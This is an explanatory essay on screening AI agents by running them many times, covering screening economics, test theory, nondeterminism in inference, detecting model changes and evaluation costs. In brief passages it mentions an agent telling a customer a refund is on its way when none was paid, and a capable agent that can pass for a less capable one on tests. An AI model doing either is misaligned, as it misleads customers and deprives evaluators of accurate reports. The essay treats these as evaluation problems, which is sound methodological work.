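# Screening AI agents when they can be copied and tested many times

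## Screening workers and screening AI agents

An employer hiring for a customer service job may give each candidate a work test, in which the candidate spends an hour answering sample complaints and a supervisor marks the answers. Most candidates take the test only once, because a second attempt would take another hour and they would remember the first. A firm considering an AI agent for the same job can give it the same complaints a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and count how often it handles them correctly.

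Economists use the term screening for testing candidates before relying on them, to accept the competent and reject the rest. Firms can screen both workers and AI agents, but economists developed the theory in the 1970s with human workers in mind. AI agents seem much easier to screen because a firm can copy and restart them, though how much easier depends on how well a thousand test results can predict an agent's work outside the test.

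### The economics of sorting

In *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, Stiglitz (1975) uses "screening" to mean identifying the qualities of workers, bonds or brands of car. A screening device is anything that sorts by quality, and his example is an egg sorter.

His simplest model has two kinds of worker on an assembly line where nobody can see each worker's contribution, so employers pay everyone the average. Workers know their own ability and can prove it with a perfectly accurate test, which has a fixed price per person. Suppose half the workers produce 10, half produce 6, and the test costs 3. If nobody takes it, everyone earns 8, and an able worker who paid 3 to earn 10 would be left with only 7. But if all the other able workers have certificates, employers assume that anyone without one produces 6 and pay accordingly, so paying 3 to earn 10 is worthwhile.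 Both outcomes can last. In the second, able workers keep 7 and the others earn 6, so everyone is poorer than if nobody had taken the test, and output is unchanged.

Screening is worth its cost when it also changes who does what. Stiglitz imagined a typist who would make a good plumber and a plumber who would make a good typist. Once someone discovers this and they swap jobs, more typing and more plumbing get done. The same applies to a firm choosing software, since a bad choice produces bad work.

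The model assumes that the full price buys a perfectly accurate test and that anything less buys no useful information. But Stiglitz remarked that screening for many jobs is "far from perfectly accurate". An inaccurate test accepts some unsuitable people and rejects some suitable ones.

### An agent that handles refunds

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to complete a task. It consists of a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) and its scaffold, tools and settings. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools and runs the loop of actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, treats the model and the scaffold as one unit in testing. A firm that rewrites the instructions or swaps a tool therefore has a new candidate, even if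 the model is the same.

An online shop might want an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes in, the agent has to identify the customer, look up the shop's refund policy, pay or decline the refund, and tell the customer the outcome. The scaffold gives the model a tool for each step, such as a query to the customer database or an instruction to the payment system.

To screen this agent, the shop needs test tasks, each with fixed inputs and a definition of success. Anthropic's guide gives an example in which the agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. In such tests, a second language model often plays the customer, and a grader (a program, a model or a person) decides whether the attempt succeeded. In the guide's example, a program checks that the ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded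 no more than 100, sent a confirmation and took no more than ten turns. A language model grades more subjective points, including whether the agent showed empathy and whether it based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

An agent's grade depends heavily on what the grader looks at. An agent can end a conversation by saying that the refund is on its way when the payment system has no record of one. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript, which is everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the shop's records at the end.

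A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task from a fresh start. Anthropic calls this a trial. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently because the model's output varies between runs. The agent's success probability on a task is the share of runs it would complete correctly over very many runs. It might be 90% on a simple request about a late parcel and 50% on one where the customer has lost the receipt. Deployment is the work the agent does with real customers and money after the shop has accepted it.

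### Two kinds of mistake

Screening can accept a candidate who is not competent, which is a false acceptance, or reject one who is, which is a false rejection. After a false acceptance, the shop's agent fails to pay some customers the refunds they are owed and pays refunds to others who have no right to them. After a false rejection, the shop goes without an agent that would have done the job, or buys a worse one.

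Suppose the shop wants an agent that succeeds on a certain refund task at least 95% of the time. It has two candidates, a weak one that succeeds 80% of the time and a strong one that succeeds 97% of the time, but it does not know these rates. The table gives the chance of each mistake under four rules for accepting an agent, assuming the runs are independent.

| Rule for acceptance | Weak agent gets in | Strong agent is turned away |
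|---|---|---|
| One run, which must succeed | 80% | 3% |
| Ten runs, at least nine successes | 38% | 3% |
| Ten runs, all successes | 11% | 26% |
| 1,000 runs, at least 950 successes | practically 0% | under 0.1% |

The weak agent usually passes a single run. Ten runs help, but the shop then has to choose where to set the bar. Raising it from nine successes to ten lets fewer weak agents pass but fails many more strong ones. A thousand runs nearly eliminate this tradeoff. The weak agent will normally succeed in 775 to 825 of them and the strong one in 959 to 981, so the shop can set the bar between those ranges, at 950.

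An employer with human candidates is stuck near the top of that table.

### Hidden competence and hidden effort

An employer cannot see how able a worker is (hidden competence) or how hard the worker tries (hidden effort). Economists call the resulting problems adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively. The wider distinction between hidden information and hidden action goes back to Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*. Employers can remain unsure of a worker's ability after hiring. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, reviewed seven years of labour-market models and found that most start from differences in ability that the employer cannot readily see at the time of hiring, or even soon afterwards.

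Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, model an AI agent's ability and effort in one formula. The value of a job is *Z*(*θ*, *a*), where *θ* is the agent's type, roughly its ability, and *a* is its action, roughly its effort. *Z* rises with both and also depends partly on chance. The client sees only the result, not *θ* or *a*, so payment can depend only on the result. If a job is botched, the client cannot tell whether the cause was low ability, low effort or bad luck.

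One argument that AI agents will not hold back effort is that they have nothing to gain by it. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a paper on markets in which AI agents take part, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that people get satisfaction from pay and AI agents do not, although a developer can program an agent to pursue money as a means to something else. Zhang and colleagues still expect moral hazard. Many sellers charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes, so they profit when an agent is long-winded. Faults in training can also cause an agent to behave in ways its client would not want. The pricing problem comes from the seller's ordinary commercial interests, while the training problem concerns the agent itself and is harder to dismiss.

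Hidden competence remains a problem even when the agent does its utmost on every job. If *a* in the formula is fixed at the level the client would choose, *Z* still depends on *θ*, which the client does not know. In *The principal's other problems*, Hendry (2002) assumed honest and dutiful agents throughout and reached essentially the same predictions, with one exception, as the standard theory, which assumes self-seeking ones. He called the problem honest incompetence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the idea to software that buys things on someone's behalf. Such an agent may act on a vendor's page that the buyer never sees and would have rejected, and the buyer loses money even though nobody's interests diverged.

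This kind of incompetence is hard to notice in an AI agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, describes an agent that hands part of a contract review to another agent that advertises the right skill. The second agent returns a clean, well-organised summary of the indemnification clauses, but the summary is wrong because the agent runs on a cheaper model that loses track of which party indemnifies which. No error message appears and nothing times out. Mittal calls this fault "confident-wrong" and stresses that it involves no intent to deceive.

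Asking the agent how good it is will not settle the matter either, because language models are poor at estimating their own competence. This also makes a method from the older theory less useful. Stiglitz showed that if workers know their own ability and the employer's check is perfectly accurate, the employer can let them declare their ability and impose a large fine on anyone who overstates it. Nobody then lies, and the employer never has to run the check. The method requires a candidate who knows their own ability and cares about the fine. A shop could instead fine the company that sells the refund agent, but the company may not know how well the agent will handle this shop's requests.

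The remaining option is to test the agent. Test results are better evidence than claims because, as *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) points out, a capable agent can pass for a less capable one, but a less capable agent cannot necessarily fake an ability it lacks. In the simplest test, which Mittal calls a challenge, the client sends the agent a task whose answer the client already knows, and checks the response before handing over the real contract.

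### The argument from repetition

If one challenge is informative, a thousand should be more informative, and testers can feasibly give a software agent a thousand. The argument that repetition solves the problem of hidden competence has four premises.

1. A firm can rerun an agent as if it had never tested it.
2. Extra runs cost almost nothing.
3. So the firm can learn the agent's performance on the test as precisely as it likes.
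4. Performance on the test predicts performance in deployment.

If all four hold, the shop can find out how well the refund agent will handle real customers before the first one writes in, and both kinds of mistake should become very rare.

The first premise is about memory. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a game theory paper, describes AI agents as unusual partly because one can run several copies of them and erase their memories. The shop can erase the agent's memory by deleting the conversation, restoring the test database to its original state, and restarting the same model with the same scaffold and settings. The agent then doesn't remember the frustrated customer from earlier runs.

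The second premise is that testing an AI agent costs close to nothing. Shahidi and colleagues write that software "can be costlessly copied", which leaves upkeep as the only marginal cost of supplying one more agent. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) examines the more general case, in which one player can choose to pay to simulate another and find out what it will do. In Stiglitz's example, if the price of the test falls from 3 to 0.01, the state in which nobody takes it can no longer last, because any able worker gains by paying 0.01 to earn 10 instead of 8.

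Premise 3 is meant to follow from the first two. Reruns don't change the agent, so they all measure the same one, and they are cheap, so the shop can have as many as it wants. It can therefore always move down to the last row of the table or beyond it. If it had to tell an agent at 96% from one at 97%, for example, it would order more runs.

The fourth premise differs from the others because it concerns how the tasks the shop wrote for the test relate to the tasks its customers will bring. It asserts the test's validity, meaning how well a test score predicts performance in deployment. Employers have always needed something like it. A supervisor who marks an hour of sample complaints assumes that next month's complaints will be similar enough for the mark to matter.

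## When repeated runs test the same agent

The argument from repetition starts from the premise that a firm can rerun an agent as if the agent had never been tested. Psychologists who build tests for people have relied on the same idea for decades, but only as a thought experiment.

### Mr. Brown's true score

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed this thought experiment in 1959, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick discussed it in their 1968 textbook on mental tests. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he supports the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks it again. Mr. Brown has no settled opinion, so his answer varies. After many rounds, the interviewer calculates how often he said yes.

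Lord and Novick used Mr. Brown to define what a test score is an estimate of. In classical test theory, an observed score *O* is the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*, such as the effect of a headache on the day:

*O* = *T* + *E*

*Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) points out that this equation has no content until someone explains what counts as error. Lord and Novick addressed this by defining *T* as the average of *O* over endless repetitions, with the test-taker's memory erased between them. If a task is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an AI agent's *T* is its probability of passing the task.

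"True" here means only free of random error. A supervisor who marks everyone too harshly would do so in every repetition, so the harshness is part of the true score.

The definition came from astronomy, where it needs no brainwashing because measuring a star does not change it. People learn, get tired and become familiar with the procedure, so the first test affects the second score.

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of people who took cognitive ability tests more than once. Across 134,436 people, scores rose by an average of about 0.26 standard deviations on retesting, enough to lift a candidate from the middle of the field to about the 60th percentile of first-time candidates. The gains were larger when people took the identical test again, as the argument from repetition requires, and also when they had coaching.

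In *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002) studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs and found that scores on identical tests rose on the second attempt and again on the third. Across a larger body of research, Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018) found no further gains after the third attempt, in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*.

An employer could therefore test everyone until their scores level off, but the final scores would be those of practised candidates, and it is unclear what the practice changed. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, describe three explanations. The person may have become more able, which they think unlikely for a broad mental ability. The person may be less anxious and more familiar with the format, which makes the later score a better measure of ability.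 Or the person may remember particular questions and tricks, which makes it a worse one. The score rises in all three cases, so the employer cannot tell from the increase which explanation applies. Waiting for the gains to disappear is slow, with estimates ranging from about two to thirteen years.

### A fresh copy

Erasing an agent's memory is much easier than erasing a person's. The agent keeps track of earlier steps in a conversation through text that the scaffold passes back to the model. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same while it works. Once the shop resets the agent, no trace of the earlier run is left. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, contrasts this with people, who "cannot completely forget their previous thoughts".

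Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, came about as close to the Mr. Brown case as current practice allows. They gave agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. In the main part of the study, they combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times. Every run had its own container, an isolated software environment that starts from the same files. All runs used the same data, instructions, computing budget and type of machine, and nothing carried over between runs.

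Even so, the quality of the delivered programs varied from run to run. This may seem odd, because most software does the same thing each time it starts from the same state.

### Why identical runs end differently

The main cause is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each possible next token *i* it computes a score *z*ᵢ. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

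*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*τ*)

The temperature, *τ*, controls how often the software picks lower-scoring tokens. Suppose the refund agent's next token is almost certain to be either "approve", with a score of 2, or "decline", with a score of 1. The agent writes "approve" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software skips the random draw and picks the token with the highest score.

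On most servers, repeated runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, which should make them identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from an American AI company, traces this to the way computers add. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it cancels the two large numbers first.

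A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch size varies with traffic, and common software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. The shop's request can therefore get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. This usually doesn't change the text. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the scores can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new token.

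The same multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same graphics chip, gives exactly the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab argues from this that engineers were wrong when they blamed differences between repeated runs, as they often had, on the chip's many processors, which may finish their work in a different order each time. Content also doesn't leak from one user's request into another's.

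To see how much the batches matter, the company asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for serving models.

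Agents' runs also vary because agents use tools. A payment system might respond in two seconds in one run and time out in the next, or a courier's website might change between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) studied agents fixing software bugs and found that runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. These small early differences grew into different strategies, and success rates varied even at a temperature of zero.

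A shop could try to remove all this variation by using the slower software and a simulated payment system that always responds identically. That would help its engineers reproduce a fault, but repeating the test would be useless because a thousand identical runs provide no more information than one. A lower temperature can also make the agent perform worse. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero with the same scaffold. Another, Devstral-2, did about equally well at its usual temperature and at zero. The shop should test the agent at the temperature it will use with customers.

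### What has to stay the same

If runs of the same agent can differ, the shop needs another way to tell whether two runs tested the same one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines two served models as the same if, for every prompt, they give every possible response with the same probability. By extension, two runs test the same agent if every possible course of events had the same probability in both before they began. Sampling different tokens is then ordinary run-to-run variance, but new weights make a new agent because they change the probabilities.

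Nobody can check every probability, so in practice the shop has to hold the agent's parts fixed.

| Part | A change that makes a new candidate |
|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further, or stores its numbers with fewer digits to save money |
| Scaffold | Someone rewrites the instructions |
| Settings | Someone changes the temperature or the limit on the length of a run |
| Tools | The payment system starts to return a different error message |
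| Stored memory | The agent starts with notes on earlier customers |

The shop can control most of the items in this table, but the weights are harder to control because they usually sit on the provider's servers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of each scaffold and the name of each model, but they could not fix which build of the model the provider ran, how busy its servers were or where it sent each request. Their results therefore include the effect of anything the provider changed during the study. A shop that rents its model can't control these things either, so its test results will also include the effect of any changes the provider makes during testing.

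### When the provider changes the model

Providers commonly offer a fixed version of a model under a fixed name, but customers can't easily verify that the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the Grok model with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

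To find out how often such changes happen, they checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. The rate varied by provider, with about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks, for example, and 0.8 at Chutes. If those rates are typical, a shop that tests an agent and then uses it for a year has a good chance of ending up with a different model from the one it tested.

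To run the check, a program sends the letter "x", asks for a single token, and records the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, because of the batching problem, so the program collects several readings from each date and tests whether their averages differ by more than chance would explain. In trials on models that the researchers had altered themselves, the check could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

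However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return these probabilities. For the rest, the shop has to work from the text. One method, from *You've Changed* (2025), is to collect large samples of a model's writing on different dates and use a standard statistical test to check whether they came from the same source.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper way to detect changes to a model. They send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. On these inputs, two or more tokens have almost equal scores, so even a small change to the model can alter its answer. Finding enough of these inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tried, and the method cost about a thirtieth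 as much as the next best one that uses only text.

These methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become better or worse at refunds, so after an alarm the shop still has to rerun its own tasks. All the methods in the 2025 comparison also had trouble detecting a light form of extra training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. And if a provider sends easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones elsewhere, a test with the letter "x" will probably reach only the cheaper model and miss changes to any other.

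Faults that affect only some requests are especially hard to handle. The 2026 paper describes bugs on Anthropic's servers in 2025 that degraded responses for weeks before anyone detected them and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose the shop's strong agent normally succeeds 97% of the time, but only 80% of the time on runs affected by such a fault. If 16% of runs are affected, its average falls to about 94%, and it will probably miss the bar of 950 successes in 1,000. That average is the right forecast for deployment if the fault persists, but if the provider fixes it the following week, the shop has turned away a good agent because of a problem that no longer exists.

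The shop can reduce the risk by running a change detector before, during and after its test, and throughout deployment. Or it can run an open model on its own machines, where nobody else can replace the weights. A hardware or software update may still change the results, though.

### When the agent remembers earlier jobs

Some agents keep notes between jobs. A refund agent might record that a certain courier's tracking page is often wrong, and handle the next complaint about that courier better. It might also record something false and repeat the mistake for months. A second run of such an agent doesn't repeat the first, because the agent, much like a human candidate, can carry over what it learned.

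The shop can erase the notes before each run, but then it learns only how the agent performs on its first day. A better option is to let the agent serve 500 customers, save its notes, and start a thousand copies from those notes on the same complaint. This measures the agent's success probability after 500 customers very precisely, which no employer could do with a person. But the notes keep growing, so the figure may be out of date a month later.

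To learn how the agent develops, the shop has to treat a whole sequence of conversations as one run. The agent starts with no notes and serves 500 customers, then the shop erases everything and begins again. This restores the conditions of the thought experiment, but each repetition takes 500 conversations. They count as one test rather than 500, because one bad note after the tenth customer could spoil the remaining 490 conversations.

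Memory can also build up outside the agent. Suppose the agent pays a refund in the first run and nobody resets the test database. In the second run, the agent finds that the refund has already gone through. If the grader checks only whether the database shows a refund, it will pass an agent that did nothing.

### When runs fail together

Even when every run uses the same agent and starts clean, the shop can overestimate how much it has learned. The odds for the weak and strong agents were calculated assuming that runs are independent, meaning that once the shop knows the success probability, the result of one run gives no information about another. A shared fault breaks this assumption. If the test payment system goes down for ten minutes while 50 of the 1,000 runs are in progress, all 50 fail. The strong agent can then expect only about 922 successes, and the shop will almost certainly reject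 it. With independent runs, the chance of rejecting the strong agent was under 0.1%.

Statisticians have a formula for the damage. Suppose the shop launches its runs in groups of *m*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group. It is 0 if being in the same group makes no difference and 1 if the whole group always succeeds or fails together. With *n* runs in all and a success probability of *p*, the variance of the measured success rate is

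*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With independent runs, the part in square brackets is 1. With 1,000 runs in groups of 50 and a correlation of only 0.1, it is 5.9, and the test is about as precise as 170 independent runs. With a correlation of 1, the test is as precise as 20 independent runs.

A cache stores earlier results so that a computer doesn't have to repeat work. If the scaffold caches complete answers and returns the old one whenever it sees the same request, a thousand runs amount to one run and 999 copies of it. The shop would see either 1,000 successes or none, and might mistake this for perfect consistency. The caching that many providers do is harmless. They store the model's calculations on the opening text that all runs share, such as the shop's instructions. This can slightly change the order of the sums, but the model still writes a new answer each time.

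Spreading the runs over several days and machines limits how many a single fault can affect. When the shop compares two agents, it should also alternate between them, so that a temporary problem affects both. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka similarly ran every agent on all four of their machines in their main comparison. If the shop wants to discard runs that hit a fault in the test equipment, it should write the rule before it sees the grades, or it will be tempted to look for faults only in the runs that failed.

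Borsboom and colleagues wrote of repeated observations in general: "Almost independent, yes; practically independent, yes; truly independent, no." A shop can check how close its runs are to independent by recording when each one took place. If 30 failures are scattered evenly over a week of testing, they probably come from the agent, but if 25 of them fall within the same ten minutes, the shop should check the server first.

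## What a test is worth and what it costs

The second premise in the argument from repetition is that extra runs cost almost nothing. Whether the cost is negligible depends on what the test is worth. A $400 bill for testing hardly matters to a shop that will receive a million refund requests, but a shop that expects a thousand might do better to choose an agent without testing.

Psychologists who study hiring have a formula for the value of a test. Hubert Brogden worked out most of it in 1949, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser added the cost of testing in 1965:

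value = hires × tenure × validity × standard deviation of performance in money × average test score of those hired − cost of testing

Tenure is the number of years people stay. Validity is a correlation, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The standard deviation of performance is how much more a worker one standard deviation above average produces in a year than an average worker, measured in money. The test score is measured in standard deviations above the average candidate.

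### Choosing a person

Suppose an employer tests ten candidates and hires the one with the highest score. All the inputs here are illustrative. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that lead is luck, or skill at things the job doesn't need, so the formula multiplies it by the validity. With a validity of 0.4, the employer can expect someone whose performance is about 0.62 standard deviations above average. If one standard deviation is worth $20,000 a year and the person stays three years, the test is worth

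1 × 3 × 0.4 × $20,000 × 1.54 = $36,960

before costs.

The formula often gives large answers, partly because it compares the test with hiring at random, which few employers do. In a worked example in *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to software for these calculations, an employer spends $75,000 on testing, hires 100 people for three years and has a net gain of about $7.3 million. If the employer in the first example already used an interview with a validity of 0.3, replacing it with the new test would raise validity by only 0.1, a gain worth $9,240.

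The validity figure is disputed. Researchers can usually measure job performance only for people who got the job, and those people tend to have similar test scores, which makes the correlation between scores and performance look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that earlier reviews had often adjusted too much. Their own estimates are mostly 0.10 to 0.20 lower. The highest is for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. If an employer lowers its validity estimate from 0.6 to 0.4, the estimated value of the test falls from about $55,000 to $37,000.

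Critics replied that the new estimates are too low, especially for tests of general mental ability, because they leave out a correction in many studies that need some correction. The disagreement is about how similar existing employees' test scores are, which many of the original studies did not record.

In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) went on to ask what the lower figures mean for employers. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, summarise their answer as being that methods tailored to a particular job generally predict performance in it better than general ones. If the same holds for agents, the shop would learn more from testing them on its own refund requests than from a public ranking of models.

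A worked example in AIHR's *Utility Analysis Revised*, a guide from a training company for personnel staff, assumes that an existing procedure costs €500 per applicant and one that adds psychological tests costs €2,000. These assumptions give a rough sense of scale. Ten applicants would cost €5,000 or €20,000, a substantial part of what the test is worth, and the employer would have to pay again at the next vacancy.

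### Choosing an agent

For an agent, the number of tasks takes the place of hires and years. Suppose the shop tests ten candidate agents and uses the best one for a million refund requests. A standard deviation of performance is worth 5 cents a request, which is what the shop would save if a good agent botched five fewer requests in every hundred than an average one and each botched request cost $1 to put right. With the same validity as before, to keep the two cases comparable, the test is worth

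1,000,000 × 0.4 × $0.05 × 1.54 = $30,800

before costs. So choosing one agent for a million small tasks is worth about as much as choosing one employee for three years.

The test's value depends heavily on how much a botched request costs. At $20 instead of $1, the same test would be worth $616,000. The value also grows in proportion to use, from $308 for 10,000 requests to about $3 million for 100 million.

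The cost of testing doesn't grow with the number of copies. A shop that tests ten candidate agents pays the same for those tests whether it then runs one copy of the winner or five hundred. An employer with a hundred vacancies has to find a hundred good people and test each new group of applicants.

An agent that handles more requests is therefore worth testing more thoroughly. If another $2,000 of testing raised the validity from 0.40 to 0.45, the shop would gain about 0.4 cents per request and recover the $2,000 after roughly 520,000 requests. An employer would gain $4,620 per hire from the same improvement, but would have to buy the longer test each time.

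"Once" here means once per version. If the provider changes the model after 200,000 requests, the number of requests in the formula falls from a million to 200,000. The formula also uses only averages, so it leaves out the risk of having every copy depend on a single choice.

### Writing the tasks and building the place to run them

Testing an agent has five costs. The shop pays to write the tasks and to build an environment where agents can attempt them. For every run, it also pays for computing, grading, and any harm the agent does during the test. The second premise is about extra runs, so strictly it covers only the last three costs, although the shop needs tasks before it can rerun them.

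Writing a refund task means inventing a customer and an order, deciding what the agent should do, and specifying how the grader will check for it. If an employee paid $30 an hour takes half an hour per task, 50 tasks cost $750. Tasks that test harder work need more expensive writers. PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, has 8,316 grading criteria, or more than 400 per paper.

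*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes a test made from 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68. A public library already had 50 of them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation because a proof of a wrongly stated problem would be worthless.

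Tasks can also become less useful over time. According to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the test's 68 problems by the end of October 2026, two months after the launch. Published solutions may end up in the training data of later models, so Epoch AI can compare those models fairly only on the unsolved problems. A shop can keep its own tasks private, but it will have to rewrite some of them whenever its refund policy changes.

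The environment for the refund agent includes a test database, a simulated payment system and a simulated customer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what such equipment involves. Kapoor and colleagues built a public ranking of agents on nine benchmarks (published sets of test tasks with fixed graders). They report that setting up one benchmark used to take as much as a week of someone's work, and running it one task at a time could take weeks. They therefore wrote software that spreads the runs over hundreds of rented machines and finishes in hours. The equipment also needs maintenance. For example, several scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed one option from its interface.

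### The computing bill

Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 a run. Testing one agent once on every task in a benchmark cost an average of $13 for the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 for the most expensive, in which agents carry out errands on websites. The team did not test Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive Anthropic model, on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

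One of the nine, TAU-bench Airline, resembles the refund job. An agent changes flight bookings for a simulated passenger, and a program compares the airline's database with the correct result. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of the benchmark's 50 tasks at $22, or 44 cents a run, with a range from 1 cent to $3.61. The ranking's page, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists costs from $0.31 to $180.49 for the whole set, depending on the agent. Those costs don't account for the discounts that providers give when many requests share the same opening text.

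Some of these figures are twice what they should be. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated costs from the ranking's published logs. The logging software had recorded many model calls twice, once for the program that made the call and once for the provider's software inside it, and the ranking's totals included both. Of 134 evaluations with logs, 70 had double the correct cost and 46 were right. One agent's airline tasks are listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99. The maintainers confirmed the error and posted a notice, but by early November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs. The median airline run may therefore have cost as little as 22 cents.

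Even at 44 cents a run, testing one candidate a thousand times costs the shop only $440. Testing all ten costs $4,400, about a seventh of what the test is worth at a million requests. The same test would be worth only $3,080 to a shop with 100,000 requests, so that shop would lose money on it. It could spend less by first running each candidate 50 times, then doing the thousand runs only for the best two or three.

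Ndzomga found another way to save, by keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed. A task that everyone passes or everyone fails does little to separate the candidates. This rule removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the agents' ranking. However, the short tests were much worse at predicting an agent's score on the full set, especially when the agent used a new scaffold. The shop could use the short version to find its best candidate but would need the full set to check whether that candidate meets its 95% bar.

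Computing gets expensive when tasks are long or difficult. In Ndzomga's figures, a run on a software bug costs a median of $3.26 and as much as $32. Epoch AI allows each agent $300 and 72 hours of working time per Erdős problem. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that did best, solved two of the 68 problems in a test that cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then gave it more attempts, most with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000.

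Most of that money was spent on failed attempts. The solutions cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but an agent that is making no progress tends to keep going until its budget runs out, so a weak candidate can cost more to test than a strong one.

Lowering the spending limit reduces the cost of a test but also changes what it measures. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran agents with very large budgets on tasks in fields including software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and concluded that a fixed budget can understate what agents can do. For the shop, the right limit is the one it will set in deployment. If it plans to stop an agent after 50 cents' worth of tokens, a success that took $5 doesn't show that the agent can do the task within that limit.

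### Falling prices and rising bills

Testing may not become cheap in the next few years. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software bugs. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, but the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of three to 18 a year.

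The bill can rise even as the price of computing falls, because better models are often larger and write much more before they answer. In the paper's example, if the price falls to a tenth but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computing, the bill goes up tenfold.

At those rates, a shop could repeat its $440 test next year for $44 to $88 if it is satisfied with today's standard, but it might pay $1,320 to $7,920 if it insists on testing the strongest model each year. These projections are rough, because the estimate for software bugs rests on so few models that it is consistent with no fall in price, and because the paper leaves out the newer and longer agent benchmarks, which it describes as "becoming prohibitively expensive".

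Repeating a test multiplies its cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, calculates that running everything in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* eight times would cost about $320,000, compared with $40,000 for one run. An employer's costs would multiply in the same way if it interviewed each candidate eight times.

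### Who checks the work

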